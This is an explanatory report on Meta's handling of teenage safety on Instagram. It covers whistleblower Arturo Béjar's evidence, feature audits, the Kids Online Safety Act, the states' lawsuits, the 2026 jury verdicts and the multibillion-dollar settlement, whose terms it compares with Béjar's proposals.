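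The testers acknowledged that they had not measured how often real teenagers came to harm, and recommended surveys like BEEF for that purpose. Meta said the new protections had reduced teenagers' night-time use of Instagram and the amount of sensitive content and unwanted contact they met there. Those are the right things to measure, but Meta's statement gave no figures. Without published surveys from before and after the launch, outsiders cannot tell whether the 13% has fallen.

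A wider audit in 2026 had similar results. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that the Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and found that only 35 both worked as described and were realistic for children to find and use. The companies largely disputed this. Instagram failed on 20 of 29 features and Snapchat on eight of 11, according to Northeastern University. Instagram's 69% failure rate is close to the 64% of features rated red in 2025, but the tests used different criteria, so the small rise does not mean its tools got worse.

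### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, are the lead sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would impose a "duty of care", requiring social media companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. At the January 2024 hearing, Snap and X supported the bill, while Meta, TikTok and Discord did not commit to supporting it.

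Civil-liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, have opposed the act on free-speech grounds. They fear that companies facing lawsuits over harm to minors would take down lawful posts about topics like sexuality or eating disorders, including posts that help young people. Critics also worry about privacy, because a company that must treat minors differently has a reason to collect more information about every user's age.

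The objection about censorship applies less to Béjar's proposals. He told the Senate that he opposed censorship, and most of his measures would require companies to ask questions and publish the answers, regardless of what content they removed. A button for reporting unwanted contact would also let a teenager object to a message without stopping the sender from speaking elsewhere. Privacy is more of a problem, because his survey would ask minors about sexual harassment and break down the answers by age, race and location, which could identify someone in a small enough group. He wanted companies to publish only anonymised totals, which would protect privacy if regulators also set a minimum group size.

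A duty of care could also discourage the kind of research Béjar wants, because a company liable for harms it could foresee has a reason not to run a survey that would reveal them. Mandatory surveys would remove that choice, so a duty of care would work better with them than alone.

Congress has not agreed on the duty of care. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety without it, by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which includes the duty and covers AI chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The vote sent the Kids Online Safety Act to the full Senate, but Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, noted that lawmakers would still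 have to settle their differences with the House. By early December 2026 neither version had become law.

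## The states' lawsuits and the 2026 settlement

On October 24, 2023, two weeks before Béjar's Senate hearing, the attorneys general of 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California. Other attorneys general filed their own suits the same day, and Platformer's *The states sue Meta over child safety* put the total at 41 states and the District of Columbia. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue a company under consumer-protection law on behalf of the public.

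The 233-page joint complaint was heavily redacted, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Coalition of States Sues Meta for Alleged Harms to Children and Teens* (2023). A fuller version came out about a month later. By then, Béjar had made the main survey results public.

### What the states alleged

The states relied on three legal theories. First, they argued that Meta deceived the public by saying Facebook and Instagram were safe when its own research showed otherwise. Second, they argued that Meta unfairly designed features to keep young people using the apps longer than was good for them, which can be illegal even if a company lies to no one. The third theory was based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires a company to get a parent's consent before collecting data from a child under 13 if it knows the child's age or aims its service at children.

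Massachusetts sued in state court and added a claim of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) listed the features it considered unfair, including constant notifications, infinite scroll, autoplaying videos and posts that soon disappear. It also objected to "intermittent variable rewards", such as likes that arrive at unpredictable times and give users a reason to keep checking.

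The state's deception claim was closer to Béjar's complaint. The state said Meta suggested that harmful material was "vanishingly rare" and hid how often its own research found people being harmed. It also pointed out that only Meta had the data, so parents could not check what the company told them.

New Mexico sued in December 2023, focusing on sexual exploitation. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said Meta had failed to protect young users from child sexual abuse material and had let adults solicit explicit images from them. According to Fortune (2024), passages unsealed the next month cited employees' messages and presentations from 2020 and 2021, which showed that Meta knew adult strangers could contact children on Instagram. Of the suits described here, New Mexico's dealt most directly with the kind of advances behind Béjar's 13% figure, most of which came from strangers.

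### The enforcement reports as evidence of deception

In the joint complaint, the states contrasted the prevalence figures in Meta's enforcement reports with the results of its internal surveys. In its report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that violated its rules on bullying and harassment. In BEEF, an internal survey Instagram ran at the start of that quarter, 28.3% of respondents said they had witnessed bullying in the past seven days and 8.1% said they had been the target. Meta estimated the prevalence of suicide and self-injury content at no more than about 0.05% of views, while 6.7% of BEEF respondents said they had seen self-harm content in the past seven days.

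Prevalence counts views and BEEF counts people, so these figures do not contradict each other or show that bullying was 500 times as common as Meta admitted. The states called TRIPS and BEEF rigorous surveys but did not work out how much of the gap came from users and Meta defining bullying differently.

An accurate statement can still mislead if it leaves out something important, so the states did not have to show that the prevalence figures were false to claim deception. They argued that a parent who read "0.05%" would conclude that a child was very unlikely to meet bullying on Instagram. In Meta's favour, the company stated in its reports that the figures counted views, and a careful reader would not take them for a count of victims. But few parents know how far apart the two measures can be, and Meta had figures on victims that it did not publish.

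Meta published the report in November 2021, about a month after Béjar had emailed Zuckerberg about the gap between prevalence and what users experienced. By then, the company's leaders could no longer say that nobody had pointed out the problem, which is probably the most useful thing the email established for the states' case. But the email was one adviser's argument, and an executive could have read it and honestly thought prevalence was the better measure.

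Meta said the complaint mischaracterised its work by using selective quotations and cherry-picked documents.

### What the internal documents added

Béjar's own papers show that he warned Meta, which by his account did very little in response. The states could demand company records, and they used those records to argue that his experience was part of a pattern.

One set of documents concerned staffing. Massachusetts alleged that Meta "repeatedly decided not to invest" in well-being, which is consistent with Nick Clegg's failed request for engineers in 2021. Refusing a budget request is legal and common at large companies, but the state cited the refusals as evidence that Meta had misrepresented its priorities when it told the public it put well-being ahead of profit. The argument's weakness is that "prioritise" is vague. A company can spend a great deal on safety, refuse a request for more,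 and still believe it has its priorities right.

Massachusetts made the same argument about product changes it said Meta had vetoed, including Project Daisy, a plan to hide the number of likes on posts, and a ban on image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Zuckerberg defended the decision on filters in a deposition that lawyers played to the New Mexico jury. He said he cared about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves" and had not found the examples of harm convincing, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a real reason, and it shows that he considered the question and wanted convincing evidence of harm before he would restrict a feature.

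The documents on younger children were more damaging. Meta bans children under 13, but the unsealed federal complaint alleged that Meta had received millions of reports of underage users on Instagram and disabled only a fraction of the accounts, according to Cheddar. Some of those reports may have been mistaken or malicious, so their number is not a count of children. The reports matter mainly because liability under COPPA can depend on what a company knew. Meta's defence that its rules kept young children out is harder to accept if people kept telling the company that the rules were not working.

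*Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) describes another document, in which Zuckerberg asked his senior managers whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health. This was in September 2021, as the press was reporting on Frances Haugen's disclosures. An automated news digest, Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research*, gives a milder account, in which he was considering a change of approach and compared Meta with Apple. According to the digest, managers discussed outsourcing sensitive studies or disbanding some teams, but favoured central control of the research. Meta replied that it remained committed to transparent research.

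When Béjar asked Zuckerberg on October 5 to pay for more research into bad experiences, Zuckerberg had recently asked whether the company should do less of it. That could explain why Béjar got no answer, though nothing in the accounts of Zuckerberg's email connects the two. The email also doesn't show that Zuckerberg stopped the research, but it is good evidence that he saw research as a risk to the company once employees might leak it.

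### The verdicts and the June ruling

New Mexico's case was the first to reach a jury, in Santa Fe. Béjar told jurors that product safety had become a secondary concern by the time he returned in 2019. He blamed competition with TikTok, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial*. On March 24, 2026, the jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta. A New Mexico court has also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg’s culture*.

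On March 25, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent, according to an NPR headline preserved by Stealth Edit Watch, a site that tracks changes to news pages. Béjar had testified in that trial too. *Meta Knew About Addiction Issues and Misled Parents, Whistleblowers Testify in Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he told jurors Meta's leaders knew of "staggering" rates of harm to children and buried the problem.

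Meta tried to end the states' federal case before trial by asking for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the facts leave a jury nothing to decide. The court refused at the end of June, which meant only that a reasonable jury could find for the states. It also found that Meta had not obtained parents' consent in the way COPPA requires, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). That finding settled part of the case against Meta, but consent matters under COPPA only if the law applied to the users in question.

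The trial was due to cover the consumer-protection claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, along with the COPPA claims of 29 states. State lawyers had submitted a calculation that put the maximum penalty at about $1.4 trillion, which Meta challenged. According to Michigan Public (2026), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told reporters the states were not seeking a specific amount and suggested that a year's revenue, about $200 billion, might be appropriate.

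### Béjar on the stand in Oakland

A week before the trial, Meta asked the court to exclude Béjar, saying he had sent self-deleting Signal messages that were relevant to its defence (Swift, 2026, *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*). A defendant can fairly complain about lost messages, particularly when the witness has become a campaigner against it. The judge still let him testify, and he became the states' first witness on August 18.

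Béjar told the jury that Zuckerberg was the one person who could have changed Meta's priorities. "If Mark makes something a priority, mountains move in months," he said, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). He said the culture Zuckerberg had created made it "practically impossible" to deliver safety and well-being features, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Zuckerberg had written in 2021 that it was "just not true" that Meta put profit over safety, a claim Béjar called inaccurate.

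Béjar had some basis for saying so, because he had dealt with Zuckerberg dozens of times. But his regular meetings with the executive team were during his first period at the company. His account of what Zuckerberg wanted during Béjar's later years as a consultant depends more on what he saw happen to safety proposals and on the unanswered email.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* that Béjar also accused the company of a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 and said that employees' pay was tied to keeping kids online. The claim about pay is useful because company records could confirm or refute it, whereas a claim about culture is hard to check.

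Béjar said that Meta's safety features were "designed to fail". His example was quiet mode, which mutes notifications only if users switch it on. He said most never will, and compared it to a car whose driver has to turn on the air bag before every journey. He is probably right that few teenagers turn on optional settings, but low use doesn't prove that Meta wanted the feature to fail. The criticism also applies less to Teen Accounts, which mute notifications at night by default.

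On cross-examination, Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff asked whether Béjar and his colleagues had solved any of the risks they had worked on. Béjar said they had not, though the teams were full of qualified people he respected. The admission helped Meta, because it is harder to blame a company for not fixing problems that good, well-intentioned engineers had also failed to fix. It helped less against the deception claim, because if Meta's own experts had not solved these problems, the company had all the more reason to be candid with parents about how common they were.

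Adam Mosseri defended Instagram's safety record in testimony on August 25 (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*). Meta signed a settlement the same day.

### The consent judgment

The court entered the consent judgment, an order whose terms both sides had agreed to, on August 26, in the second week of a trial expected to last about six. The parties had been negotiating for more than two years, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta admitted no fault, and the Oakland jury never decided whether the enforcement reports had deceived anyone.

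A coalition of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories reached a $17 billion settlement with Meta, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas are not in the coalition. Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the total to about $18 billion, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026).

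Excluding Texas, Meta guaranteed about $12.2 billion over ten years, and the sum can rise to about $17.2 billion. The guaranteed part averages $1.22 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the $201 billion in 2025 revenue reported by PBS. Meta said it would pay the rest, 30% of the money, only if TikTok and YouTube adopted the same safety measures and made a similar payout, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. This condition gives the states a financial reason to pursue both companies.

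The main changes apply to users under 18:

- Daily use stops at two hours unless a parent lifts the limit. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit falls to one hour.
- The apps are blocked from midnight to 6 am unless a parent allows access. The block would run from 10 pm to 7 am if other platforms joined.
- Notifications are off by default at night and during school hours.
- Meta may not show teenagers the number of likes or reactions, or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic procedures.
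- Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised.

The order also requires Meta to do more to detect users under 18 and remove those under 13, and bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as a continuation of its long-standing work for parents and teenagers, and said the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too.

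The hidden likes and the ban on filters are close to the two measures that Massachusetts accused Meta of vetoing. The time limits address Béjar's air-bag objection because they apply by default unless a parent acts. However, California's summary lists no ban on infinite scroll or automatic video, which he had called "inherently unsafe for teenagers".

### How the terms compare with Béjar's proposals

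The settlement focuses much more on how long teenagers use Instagram than on finding out what happens to them there. Béjar's plan centred on surveying teenagers about bad experiences and publishing the results, but California's summary of the settlement includes neither requirement.

| Béjar's proposal | Closest term in California's summary | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Survey teenagers about harm in the past seven days and publish the results | None | – |
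| Survey teenagers on whether they can get help, with penalties below 90% | Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours | Measures speed, not whether the response helped |
| Add a button for unwanted contact in direct messages | An "enhanced mechanism" for reporting potentially harmful content | No separate option for unwanted advances |
| Give teenagers support whether or not they file a report | Better supervision tools for parents | Depends on a parent being involved |
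| Publish quarterly figures on each step of the reporting flow | An independent auditor who reports regularly | No mention of publishing these figures |

The six-hour rule measures how quickly Meta replies, not whether the reply helps. If 100 teenagers report a message or comment and Meta tells 90 of them within six hours that the content broke no rule, Meta has met the target even if none of the 90 got any help. Béjar's daughter had received replies of this kind, and a faster one would have done her little good. The new reporting mechanism could still be an improvement if Meta let teenagers describe the problem in their own terms, as Facebook's reporting flow for 13- and 14-year-olds did in 2012.

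The time limits may reduce unwanted contact a little, because teenagers will spend fewer hours where strangers can reach them. However, strangers can still send messages during the overnight block, and a teenager can read a message sent at 2 am once the block ends at 6 am.

The auditor is the only part of the deal that goes further than Béjar's written proposals, which did not include an independent check of the company's figures. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who can see raw data and internal communications and report concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding", according to Tech Policy Press. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, the group that tested Instagram's tools with Béjar, said the monitoring would ensure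 that the protections "are actually effective".

That may be too optimistic, because an auditor can check the night-time block by trying to open the app at 1 am, but finding out whether fewer teenagers receive sexual advances requires asking them before and after the changes. If Meta runs such surveys, the auditor may be able to see them. But Meta once considered cutting back this research and has little reason to run the surveys voluntarily. Without them, the attorneys general would be in much the same position as the outsiders who tried to judge Teen Accounts.

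*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), an American Enterprise Institute commentary, notes that neither side gets everything it wants in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed the deal but wanted more done about Meta's data practices. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the agreement does not directly affect the thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts. Those cases can still bring Béjar's evidence, and Meta's answers to it, before other juries.
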